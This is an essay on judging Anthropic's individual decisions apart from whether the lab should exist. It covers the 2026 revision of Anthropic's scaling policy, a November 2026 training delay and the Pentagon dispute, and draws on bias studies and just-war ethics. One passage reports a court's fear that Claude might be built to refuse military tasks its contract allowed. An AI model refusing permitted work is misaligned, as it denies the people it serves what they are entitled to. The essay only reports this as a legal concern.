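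When it announced the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that the old policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and rivals had followed with policies of their own. Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found the thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

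Governments had meanwhile become more interested in competing than in safety. Anthropic also doubted it could meet the higher standards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that it was not yet possible to protect a model from the most capable governments and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

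Its central argument was that the public faces the total risk from all AI companies. If one company pauses while others with weak protections continue, those others set the pace and the company that paused can no longer do useful research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

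A commenter on StanislavKrym's 2026 LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* later put rough numbers on this argument. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and only a 60% chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the assumption that stopping would leave the outcome entirely to somebody else and change nobody's mind. If a leading company gave up months of sales because it feared its own model, governments might pay more attention to that than to any safety report.

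Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises can be relied on. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic had also foreseen the competition it cited in 2026. In 2023 it already had rivals, expected them to be dangerous, and wrote a footnote about why their conduct would not excuse its own. It gave up the promise before the promise had been tested. Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals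 went ahead, had not yet arisen.

According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board defended the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows that when he hears the Sirens he will want to steer toward them. He reasons as an actualist, since he plans around what he would in fact do rather than what he could do if he were strong enough. The ropes are useful because he can't untie them when he changes his mind.

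### Whether the revision was a good decision

In Chisholm's example, a man who is going to help his neighbors ought to tell them he is coming, and a man who is not going ought not to say that he is. Likewise, a lab that would stop in an emergency ought to tell people, so that they can plan around it, and a lab that expects to continue if its rivals do ought not to promise to stop. By February 2026 Anthropic no longer intended to pause unilaterally, so it was right to withdraw its promise. Governments and employees would have been worse off relying on a promise the company did not mean to keep. Even someone who thinks Anthropic ought to stop immediately can agree with this.

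Anthropic also made the change openly, publishing its reasons, the old versions and a list of the parts of its plan that had failed. People can find out what changed without reconstructing private conversations, which they have to do for its alleged promise not to push the frontier.

Anthropic's decision to stop being willing to pause alone should be judged separately, and it had better options. It could have kept its promise to pause for only the most extreme dangers, or kept it in full and allowed exceptions only when outside experts agreed that a careless rival was about to overtake it. Either option would have dealt with the problem of unilateral pauses without letting Anthropic's managers decide when that problem had arisen. Under the new appendix, the company itself judges whether it has a lead and whether its rivals are safe, and it warns that it will often lack the information to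 tell.

The new policy did add some useful duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside reviewers must assess the report. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for such a review and approve the reviewers. These measures make it easier to see what the company is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop.

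So revising the promise was more honest than leaving it in place when Anthropic no longer meant it, but the new version was weaker than it needed to be. Neither judgment depends on whether the company should exist. Someone who considers Anthropic the best hope for safe AI can still wish it had kept a stricter rule, and someone who wants it closed can agree that if it is racing, it ought to have a strict rule, or O(strict rule | racing).

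### What the revision says about the company

The revision bears on whether Anthropic should exist mainly as evidence of what it would do in an emergency. Suppose someone thought in 2025 that there was a 60% chance (odds of 3 to 2) that Anthropic would pause when it needed to. If a lab that would not pause is twice as likely to drop such a promise as a lab that would, the odds fall to 3 to 4, or about 43%. The break-even point was 50% with the scores given earlier for a lab that must be willing to pause, so this person should now think that the world would be better off without the company. The verdict changes because the person expects different behavior from Anthropic in the future, even though its past effects are the same.

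People who never believed the promise have learned much less. The 2025 critic reported hearing from people familiar with the leadership's thinking that the policy's wording had little influence on its real decisions. If so, that is damning, but it also means that changing the wording reveals little about what Anthropic will do.

Anthropic's defense of the revision raises another problem for the founding argument, which relies on a careful lab behaving better than its rivals. If pausing alone makes the world less safe, a lab's willingness to pause alone is not worth much. A lab that pauses might then score 65 instead of 90, which is worse than the 70 for having no lab at all. Anthropic would presumably reply that a careful lab that keeps going should score higher than 50, perhaps 75. That position is coherent, but it means the case for Anthropic depends on its research, its example and its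 influence on the law, and hardly at all on its readiness to stop.

Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and he does still say of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But Procrastinate never decides not to write his review. He always means to start next week. Similarly, a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year from its models could go on sincerely believing that it can make the next one safe, and so never stop.

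### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. The delay is the best evidence so far against the prediction that Anthropic would do nothing to disturb its business, because it was voluntary and came during a race in which, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

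The strength of the evidence depends on how differently a less committed company would have behaved. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors may also have been reacting to other news, but they evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster. The commenter who gave the 80% and 60% figures noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, which would have made waiting less of a competitive disadvantage. Another LessWrong user asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and was moving on to the next stage of work as it would have done anyway. Somebody replied that an employee would expose a pretense that large, which is probably right, since many people at the company would know.

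A third participant did not expect Amodei to fake a pause unless superintelligence was only months away, because until then he would be losing trust for very little gain. The comment was a defense of Amodei, but the same reasoning makes good behavior now weak evidence, since a company that planned to abandon caution at the very end would also behave well until then. If a lab that would pause in an emergency is only 1.2 times as likely to make a delay like this as one that wouldn't, the odds in the earlier example rise from 3:4 to 3.6:4, or about 47%, which is still just short of the break-even point.

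In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced by circumstances. He also argues that a company trying to lead its rivals toward better practices leads them toward superintelligence too, which is a bad trade if its best practices are inadequate.

As in the revised policy, Anthropic is asking the whole industry to do more than it will do alone. Nolan reports that Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

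Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. If Anthropic did so while OpenAI was training a stronger model, it would be choosing to wait when its policy does not commit it to delay. That would reveal much more about the company than the first six weeks have.

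## How merging the two verdicts leads to mistakes

After the delay of November 2026, Anthropic's defenders had another good decision to cite, and its critics already had a long list of bad ones. People on both sides often treat such a list as settling whether the company should exist. Others judge each new decision by whether they think the company should exist. Neither approach works, and a small example shows why.

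### Two good decisions and a harmful lab

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% without a certain lab (an invented number). The lab can do two good things: test its models for an extra month (A) and let outside experts test them too (B).

| Situation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No lab | 20% |
| Lab does neither | 23% |
| Lab does only B | 21.5% |
| Lab does only A | 21% |
| Lab does both | 20.5% |

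Each decision reduces the risk, whether or not the lab also makes the other. A lab that makes both has made two good decisions and no bad ones, yet the risk is half a point higher than if the lab did not exist, because the rest of its work adds three points and the two decisions remove only two and a half.

How much a decision lowers the risk depends on what the lab has already done. If the lab does A first, the risk falls two points, from 23% to 21%. If it has already done B, A lowers the risk by only one point, from 21.5% to 20.5%. B lowers the risk by 1.5 points if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. The benefits overlap because the outside experts find some of the same faults as the lab's own testers.

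This makes it easy for both a defender and a critic to measure every decision correctly and still get the lab's total wrong. A defender who compares each decision with doing nothing will credit the lab with 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 points. Since the lab adds three points, the defender will conclude that it makes the world half a point safer. A critic who asks how much each decision added to the other will credit the lab with only 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points, and will conclude that it makes the world 1.5 points more dangerous.

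In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit when contributions overlap. It takes the average of what each contribution adds over every order in which they could come:

- A: (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 points
- B: (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1 point

These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the 2.5 points that the two decisions remove together. They are useful for dividing credit afterwards but can mislead someone who still has to decide. A manager who has already done B should expect A to remove one point of risk, not 1.5. If the extra month of testing would cause 1.2 points of other harm, the manager should skip it.

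Dividing the credit correctly also doesn't show what would have happened without the lab. If a more careless company would have taken its place and the risk would have been 25%, the lab makes the world two percentage points safer even if it does neither A nor B. Its existence would then be good, even though it made two bad decisions. We therefore can't judge whether a lab should exist by counting its good and bad decisions, or judge a particular decision by whether the lab should exist.

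### Four errors

A common error is to treat each mistake as proof of corruption. A LessWrong user complained that people at AI companies have very difficult jobs in which some mistakes are inevitable, but that critics use each one, "real or imagined", to attack them. A company that gets 95 out of 100 hard decisions right in a year still makes five mistakes, enough for a damning post every two or three months.

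Believing that a company is corrupt can also take the place of evidence. When a LessWrong post accused Anthropic of being untrustworthy, a commenter listed six of the post's claims and asked which ones the author had evidence for and which had only seemed plausible. One claim was that Anthropic had become about as focused on selling products as OpenAI. The commenter replied that both companies sell products but might differ greatly in how much staff, computing power and executive time they devote to them. The commenter would have preferred a few well-supported charges, because vague ones create distrust without showing that Anthropic violated any particular standard.

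The same commenter sympathized with the author's frustration that people were naively trusting Anthropic and ignoring examples of shady behavior. Some mistakes, such as giving two investors incompatible promises, are evidence of bad character because an honest company would be much less likely to make them. Misjudging how a rival will react to a new model isn't that kind of mistake.

The opposite error is to treat each good act as proof that the lab is justified. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US military could use Claude. A commenter on Wiblin's (2026) podcast episode about the dispute reported that many people in the effective altruism movement were becoming "increasingly uncritical supporters of Anthropic" just because it was standing up to somebody worse. In the invented example, doing A is an excellent decision, but the lab is still harmful afterwards.

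People also excuse a choice because a rival is worse. In a LessWrong discussion from around the time of SB 1047, someone asked a former Anthropic employee whether the company's policy work might do enough damage to affect its net impact. The former employee had been somewhat sad to hear its leaders say it was too early to regulate AI, but would still bet on Anthropic to support more good policies than any other lab. That comparison helps someone choose which lab to work for, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's leaders were right to say what they did about regulation, because they could have said something else.

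Another participant wrote that someone can believe a company does more good than harm and still be disappointed in how it uses its power, and that "(barely) net positive in expectation" is a low standard for a responsible company. The participant wanted people to spend less time asking whether the company was harmful overall and more time asking what it could best do next. A lab that does only A can always point to a rival that does neither A nor B, but the first lab could still have done both.

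Finally, people answer a specific criticism by defending the company as a whole. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who was not American noticed that Anthropic had refused only mass surveillance of Americans, and asked whether it thought mass surveillance of everyone else was fine. A commenter replied that people find something negative to say about Anthropic whatever it does. The reader could not remember criticizing the company before, and pointed out that the criticism would be just as valid from a frequent critic. The commenter apologized, agreed that it made no difference whether the people under surveillance were American, and explained that the complaint had been about critics in general, who often ignore the hard trade-offs the company faces.

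The same question got a better answer on LessWrong. One person argued that surveillance of foreigners matters less because the American government has less power over them. Another replied that the American government could share what it learned about British citizens with the British government, and that Anthropic would probably not stop this. Both were discussing the limit Anthropic had chosen, so an outsider could learn something from the exchange.

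### Experiments on similar judgments

Psychologists have studied several habits of judgment that could produce these errors. None of the experiments involved AI companies. The participants, mostly students or people recruited online, judged strangers they had just seen or read about. The results suggest why people might misjudge Anthropic but can't show how often they do.

In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested whether an overall impression changes how people see the details. They showed 118 University of Michigan students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian psychology teacher, who spoke English with a strong accent. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed discussion with his students. In the other he was cold and said he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

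The students liked the warm version much better, by 5.48 to 3.18 on an eight-point scale. Most who saw the warm version found the man's looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found the same looks and mannerisms irritating. About half of the students who saw the warm version liked his accent, but the great majority who saw the cold one found it irritating. To check that he had not smiled more when playing the warm teacher, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both.

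Most of the students asked denied that their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold teacher tended to reverse the cause and effect, believing that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. Someone who dislikes Anthropic could likewise believe that they formed their opinion by considering its decisions one at a time, when the dislike came first. A 1981 paper by Wilson and two other colleagues, subtitled *Forewarned Is Not Forearmed*, suggests that knowing about the effect is a poor defense. It may help more to imagine that a different company had made the same decision and check whether the verdict changes.

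Outcome bias also merges the two verdicts. It can make an unlucky decision look like a bad one, but results count only toward a judgment of the lab as a whole. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

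Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.7 points. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias.

In another of their experiments, 40 people rated decisions about gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. His choice scored 15.1 if he then learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if he learned that it would have won. When a lab turns down an opportunity and a rival takes it, people may similarly praise or blame the lab based on what happens to the rival.

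The first experiment was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, replicated its heart surgery case with 692 people online. Baron and Hershey's students had rated both endings, and many remembered their earlier rating and gave it again. Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one ending, which is closer to real life, and found a larger effect of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The outcome influenced even the ratings of people who said it should not matter.

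Doing good can make people think less of someone. In one of the four experiments in *Tainted Altruism* (2014), by George Newman and Daylian Cain, people read about a man who went to work where a woman worked because he wanted to win her affection. They thought less of him if he volunteered at a homeless shelter than if he took a job in a coffee shop, though only the shelter work helped anyone in need. Newman and Cain argue that people compare the volunteer with someone who would help out of kindness, but don't think to compare the coffee shop worker with anyone better.

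People may compare a lab that profits from being careful with an imaginary lab that is careful and wants no money, while expecting nothing better of a lab that never claimed to be careful. They can then think worse of the careful lab even when it has done less harm, because they have changed the baseline without noticing.

Hypocrisy makes people angrier still. Jillian Jordan and three colleagues argued in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) that condemning bad behavior is a way of signaling that you don't behave that way yourself. In their five studies, people judged someone who secretly did what they condemned more harshly than someone who directly lied about doing it. People judged hypocrites much less harshly when the hypocrites admitted to sometimes doing what they condemned.

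This may explain some of the anger at Anthropic, which warns about a race it has joined. If the warnings led people to expect that it would hold back, they have a fair complaint about its honesty. But a lab that races without expressing any misgivings does just as much damage.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a contract with the US Department of Defense in the summer of 2025. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the department at first accepted the same usage policy as other customers, but in January 2026 it asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

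The department refused to give one and threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply, or declare it a "supply chain risk". That label would stop military contractors from using Anthropic's products in at least some of their work. Until then, the government had reserved it for foreign companies such as Huawei.

Amodei published his refusal on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk, according to *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026). Anthropic sued in two federal courts on March 9, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (Mayer Brown, 2026).

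The two courts disagreed. In August a judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic while supposedly considering it a saboteur (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks that the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse expects that the full court will probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

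### Whether Anthropic was right to refuse

Anthropic could have accepted the new terms, refused privately and kept talking, refused publicly, as it did, or asked for broader limits. The case against accepting was good. Amodei pointed out that American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would therefore have allowed a lot of surveillance.

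His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He wrote that they might be critical to national defense, but that today's AI is too unreliable to control them. He offered to help the department improve it. One person on the Effective Altruism Forum admired the stand on surveillance as principled but noted that Anthropic was only saying "not yet" on weapons.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. If so, the limits would have restricted the military little. A LessWrong commenter concluded that Anthropic had kept only the limits it expected the military not to mind and had given way on the rest. Anthropic may have chosen the limits that way, but by February 26 it knew that keeping them could cost it much of its business. Wiblin adds that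 a sensible defense secretary might welcome the limits as a restraint on a less scrupulous successor.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, argued that elected leaders, not company executives, should control the military. He said that even a rule against targeting civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian. Wiblin thought this was a reasonable ground for the Pentagon to find another supplier, but not for trying to destroy Anthropic. He noted that Anthropic's contract did not allow it to suddenly cut the military off.

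Some LessWrong users thought the public refusal was unwise because Hegseth could not back down without embarrassment. They suggested that Anthropic could have said the issues were complicated and asked for more time. Others answered that Hegseth had already publicly given Anthropic a deadline of that Friday, and that Amodei had offered to help the military move to another supplier.

Refusing the Pentagon's terms was a good decision, given what Anthropic knew. The Pentagon could buy from other companies, and nobody was legally required to sell it Claude on whatever terms it wanted. It is less clear that publishing the refusal was better than another week of private talks. People who think Anthropic should not exist could agree with all of this.

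### How people judged the refusal

PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, is one opponent that mostly kept the two verdicts separate. In *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*, it wrote that the company "deserves credit" for holding to its two limits under pressure. It also called those limits the bare minimum, criticized Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause that same week, and asked why anyone had allowed the company to build such technology at all.

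It was less careful with the facts. It claimed that Amodei had called his own technology "incompatible with democratic values", but he was describing the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance. It also wrote that no other lab had spoken up for Anthropic, although Alexander had already thanked several competitors for doing so. Both mistakes make the AI industry look worse. Nisbett and Wilson's experiment suggests how a general dislike could lead to such mistakes, but haste could also explain them.

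Max Tegmark, whose institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training more powerful AI, also praised the refusal. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he commended Anthropic and OpenAI for defending the two limits but argued that people's rights should not depend on a company's internal policy and that lawmakers should write the limits into law. Someone who distrusts every lab can make that argument and still be glad that this one refused.

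A LessWrong commenter went further in separating the judgments. The commenter thought working with the military was a terrible idea because training an AI to help kill people might make it more inclined to kill in general. Adding mass surveillance would be even worse, so refusing it did some good, but probably far less than the harm of the military work. As in the invented example, the commenter saw a good decision inside a harmful enterprise.

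Others let their general view of AI labs decide how they judge a particular decision. A reader who had attended a protest at OpenAI's offices replied to PauseAI's article that people needed to realize all AI companies are bad. That may be true, but it would be equally true if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Someone on LessWrong dismissed Anthropic's refusal by arguing that if Amodei truly opposed turning AI into a weapon, he would not have got involved with the military. But Amodei doesn't oppose it, and he begins his statement by calling it existentially important to use AI to defend democracies.

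Small Wars Journal criticized Amodei for passing over what would happen to people who lose their jobs to AI before the economy adapts, then discussed Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms under the heading "A Selective Ethics". The criticism is serious, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic should have agreed to the terms, because an executive can neglect one group of people and still be right to protect another.

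Alexander, who supported Anthropic, argued mostly from the details of the case. He wrote that the Pentagon had agreed to the original terms and could cancel the contract and buy from a competitor. He was not especially worried about autonomous weapons and would not have chosen this fight himself. But he also wrote that if Amodei could show courage in any situation, that made him more confident in Amodei's other decisions.

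Anthropic had recently been saying it was less worried about AI seeking power than about people misusing AI, and Alexander had wondered whether this was an excuse to drop inconvenient safety work. He reasoned in a footnote that since the company was now risking its business to prevent misuse, it probably meant what it said, and might take power-seeking AI seriously once there was more evidence for it. This is more careful than treating the refusal as proof that Anthropic is good. But the refusal is mainly evidence that Anthropic is sincere about misuse, and a company that is firm about surveillance can still be careless about how fast it builds.

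Judging a company's character by a single decision can lead to contradictory conclusions. On February 24, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and on February 26 it refused the Pentagon. Anyone who took each decision as proof of the company's character would have concluded first that it cared only about competing, and two days later that it would risk everything for its principles.

The investor Marc Andreessen accused Anthropic's supporters of hypocrisy, saying that everyone who had wanted government control of AI was now against it. Wiblin, who had called for more government oversight for years, replied that someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes from drivers. Andreessen had merged two questions similar to the two about Anthropic: whether the government should have power over AI, and whether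 it had used that power well.

Events since February have made Anthropic's refusal look better or worse from month to month. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, protesters gathered outside its offices, and a petition to boycott ChatGPT collected more than 2.5 million signatures, according to PauseAI. Those events and the August ruling made the refusal look shrewd, while the September ruling made it look expensive. Amodei knew none of this when he refused. The courts were also deciding whether the government had acted lawfully, which doesn't depend on whether Anthropic was right to refuse.

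The refusal counts toward a judgment of whether Anthropic should exist, but how much depends on what the military did next. If OpenAI supplied the same services with weaker limits, Anthropic prevented little surveillance directly. It may have prevented some indirectly, since after the protests OpenAI said it would add a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's earlier work for the military counts as well. In his statement refusing the Pentagon, Amodei noted with pride that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Without Anthropic, the military might have waited longer for a model this capable, or got one from a company that asked for no limits.

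## When the verdict on existence should affect other judgments

Anyone can judge Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms without deciding whether the company should exist. Its share sale is much harder to judge that way, because the money was for growth. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether we can judge how soldiers fight separately from whether their war is just. Their dispute helps to show where the verdict on a lab's decisions begins to depend on whether the lab should exist.

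### Fighting by the rules in an unjust war

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer called the justice of a war and the justice of its conduct "logically independent". A country can commit atrocities in a just war, or start an unjust war and fight it by the rules. On this view, soldiers on both sides have the same rights, so an invading soldier does nothing wrong by shooting enemy soldiers, as long as he spares civilians.

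Walzer argued that a soldier gives up his right not to be attacked by becoming dangerous to others, whatever his cause. He also thought soldiers were not responsible for the war itself, because governments pressure and deceive them into fighting. In *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, Lazar (2017) adds Walzer's argument that soldiers on both sides usually fight out of loyalty and trust in their leaders, so either side would be hypocritical to blame the other for fighting.

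McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, rejected the separation. If a villain attacks you and you fight back, the danger you pose to him doesn't give him a right to kill you in self-defense. Walzer himself agreed that a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun is guilty of murder. McMahan saw little difference between the robber and an invading soldier who shoots a defender. The pressure on the soldier may excuse him, but he needs an excuse only if he has done something wrong.

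McMahan's main argument is about proportionality, the rule that an attack's harm must not be out of proportion to the good it achieves. The traditional measure of that good is how much the attack helps to defeat the enemy, but helping to win is good only if winning is good. A Nazi soldier could not justify the deaths he caused by saying they helped bring about a Nazi victory, because that victory would have been a disaster. A soldier without a just cause therefore usually has no good to weigh against the harm he does, and cannot satisfy the proportionality rule even if he tries.

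One exception is when the defenders are about to attack civilians to force a surrender. The invaders may then use force to stop them, because saving civilians is good whoever does it. But McMahan added that if the invaders could save the civilians by surrendering, they should do so.

He did not count restraint as an exception. A soldier who resists the temptation to be brutal deserves some credit, but his restraint does not justify the killing he does. McMahan retells a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose mother was traveling on a Chinese river in the 1930s when bandits held up her boat. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring. The rule left her better off, but the bandits were still robbing her.

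### How far a lab is like an army

When a lab releases a model, its defenders often weigh the harm against the revenue, influence and place at the frontier that the lab gains. These gains are good only if it is good for the lab to be stronger, just as a military advantage is good only if it is good for the side that gains it to be stronger. Someone who thinks Anthropic should not have built the models that came after Claude 3 can't count the revenue that helped fund them as a benefit.

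A decision verdict still compares two worlds that both contain the lab, but the lab may be stronger in one of them. The value of a decision therefore has two parts:

- value of a decision = *D* + *g* × *L*

The value of a lab's decision can be written as *D* + *gL*, where *D* is the value of its direct effects, *g* is how much it strengthens the lab, and *L* is how good or bad each unit of extra strength is for the world. Suppose a release has a *D* of −2 and a *g* of 5. It is worth 3 points to someone who puts *L* at 1, and −7 points to someone who puts *L* at −1. These two people agree about what the release does but reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about *L*. If *g* is close to zero, as when a lab quietly tells a hospital about a flaw in its software, they should agree about the decision too.

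This part of McMahan's argument applies to labs. Other parts do not, mainly because most of what a lab does is nothing like killing. A soldier has to justify every shot because the person he aims at has a right to live, but Anthropic needs no special justification for answering a customer's question about a spreadsheet.

McMahan's exceptions are also much more common at a lab than in a war. Few acts in an unjust war protect people from someone else's wrongdoing, but a lab can do that every day. The old flaws that Mythos Preview found in other people's software would have been exploitable even if Anthropic had never existed. But McMahan's point about surrender applies when a lab tests its own models for dangers, because the lab could also prevent those dangers by not building the models.

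In a footnote, McMahan limited his argument to wars that have no just cause. He suspected that soldiers have a different moral status when their war has a good aim but is unnecessary or does too much harm. Most of Anthropic's critics in the safety movement object to the company on similar grounds. They accept the aim of making AI safe but think building frontier models is an unnecessary or far too dangerous way to pursue it. Even if they are right, safer AI is still a good that some of Anthropic's decisions can serve.

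The pressure to serve that may excuse a conscripted soldier hardly excuses a lab's employees, because nobody is forced to join Anthropic and an engineer who resigns can easily find other work.

Although McMahan thought that soldiers on the unjust side do wrong by fighting, he wanted the laws of war to treat both sides alike. Nearly all soldiers believe their cause is just, so each side would claim any privilege that the law gave to the just side. Soldiers who expected punishment merely for having fought might also refuse to surrender. The first reason applies to AI too. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all worried about what would happen if somebody else built powerful AI first, so a law that was gentler on labs with good intentions would be gentler on all of them. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the worst or the best of the labs can still want the same safety rules for every lab.

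### Decisions that make a lab bigger

An entrenching decision mainly keeps the lab going or makes it larger. Typical examples are raising money, hiring and building data centers. Their direct effects are often small compared with the strength they add to the lab, so nearly all their value lies in *g* × *L*. It therefore makes little sense to call Anthropic's share sale a good decision without judging whether the world needs a bigger Anthropic. The sale may have been skillfully timed and priced without being a good decision.

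Even here, what matters is not whether the founders should have started the company. It is whether more of the company would be good from now on, and the two can differ, as these invented scores for the state of the world show:

| | The lab never existed | The lab stays its present size | The lab doubles in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| If growth helps | 70 | 65 | 68 |
| If growth hurts | 70 | 75 | 72 |

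Someone who regrets that a lab exists should still want it to raise money if its growth would now help. Perhaps its entry into the race did lasting damage, but a larger lab would take customers from careless rivals. If growth would hurt, even someone who is glad the lab exists should hope that investors turn it down. Perhaps it can do its best research at its present size, and doubling would only speed up the race. Supporters of Anthropic tend to overlook this second possibility and assume that if the company should exist, it should also grow.

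People who disagree about whether a lab should grow can often agree about how it should grow. For example, Anthropic's huge commitments to buy computing would make a long pause more expensive, because it needs revenue to pay for them. Shorter contracts, or ones Anthropic can cancel, should therefore appeal both to people who support the company because they expect it to stop in an emergency and to people who want it to stop today. Long contracts may be cheaper, and suppliers may insist on them before building anything, so Anthropic could have had good reasons to sign. People can weigh those reasons without first settling whether the company should exist.

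The same is true of hiring. A new employee who tests models for dangerous abilities and one who speeds up training both enlarge the company, but the tester also does work a critic may want done.

### Judging policies instead of single acts

One way to connect the two verdicts is to judge decisions as part of a general policy rather than one at a time. According to rule consequentialism, an act is right if it follows the set of rules whose wide adoption would have the best results. For a lab, this means judging its policy on releasing models, and judging each release only by whether it fits a good policy.

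This approach has an advantage, because rivals respond to what they expect a lab to do as well as to what it has just done. Suppose Anthropic makes 20 releases, and each does 1 point of good and 0.5 points of harm. Judged separately, every release is worth making, and together they are worth 10 points. But suppose OpenAI notices that Anthropic always releases as soon as it can, and permanently shortens its own schedule in response, which does another 30 points of harm. Anthropic's policy of releasing as soon as it can is then worth −20 points. Canceling any one release would hardly have helped, because OpenAI would still have expected the other 19.

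The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in *Evaluative Focal Points* (2000) that we don't have to choose between judging acts and judging rules. A focal point is whatever a moral theory evaluates, such as an act, a rule, a motive or an institution. Kagan thought that people who care about consequences should judge each of these directly by its own consequences. In *How to be a consequentialist about everything* (2008), Ord quotes him extending the idea to "atoms, the weather, sewer systems, suns".

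On Kagan's view, a good rule can sometimes require a bad act. Anthropic's original promise to pause may have been an excellent rule, because governments and rivals could plan around it, even if one pause would have let a careless competitor take over. *Global consequentialism* (Greaves, 2020) defends this view against the usual objection that it is inconsistent. The objection loses much of its force because choosing a rule and choosing what to do today are different choices with different options. The view is still awkward for a manager who has adopted the best rule and now believes that breaking it would be better, because she has to decide whether she trusts her judgment today more than her judgment when she adopted the rule.

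Elliott Thornley disputes two common arguments for judging motives and ways of making decisions as well as acts. One is that a theory about acts alone doesn't cover what kind of person to be. The dispute matters little for labs, because a company adopts a policy by doing something, such as holding a board vote, and people can judge that act.

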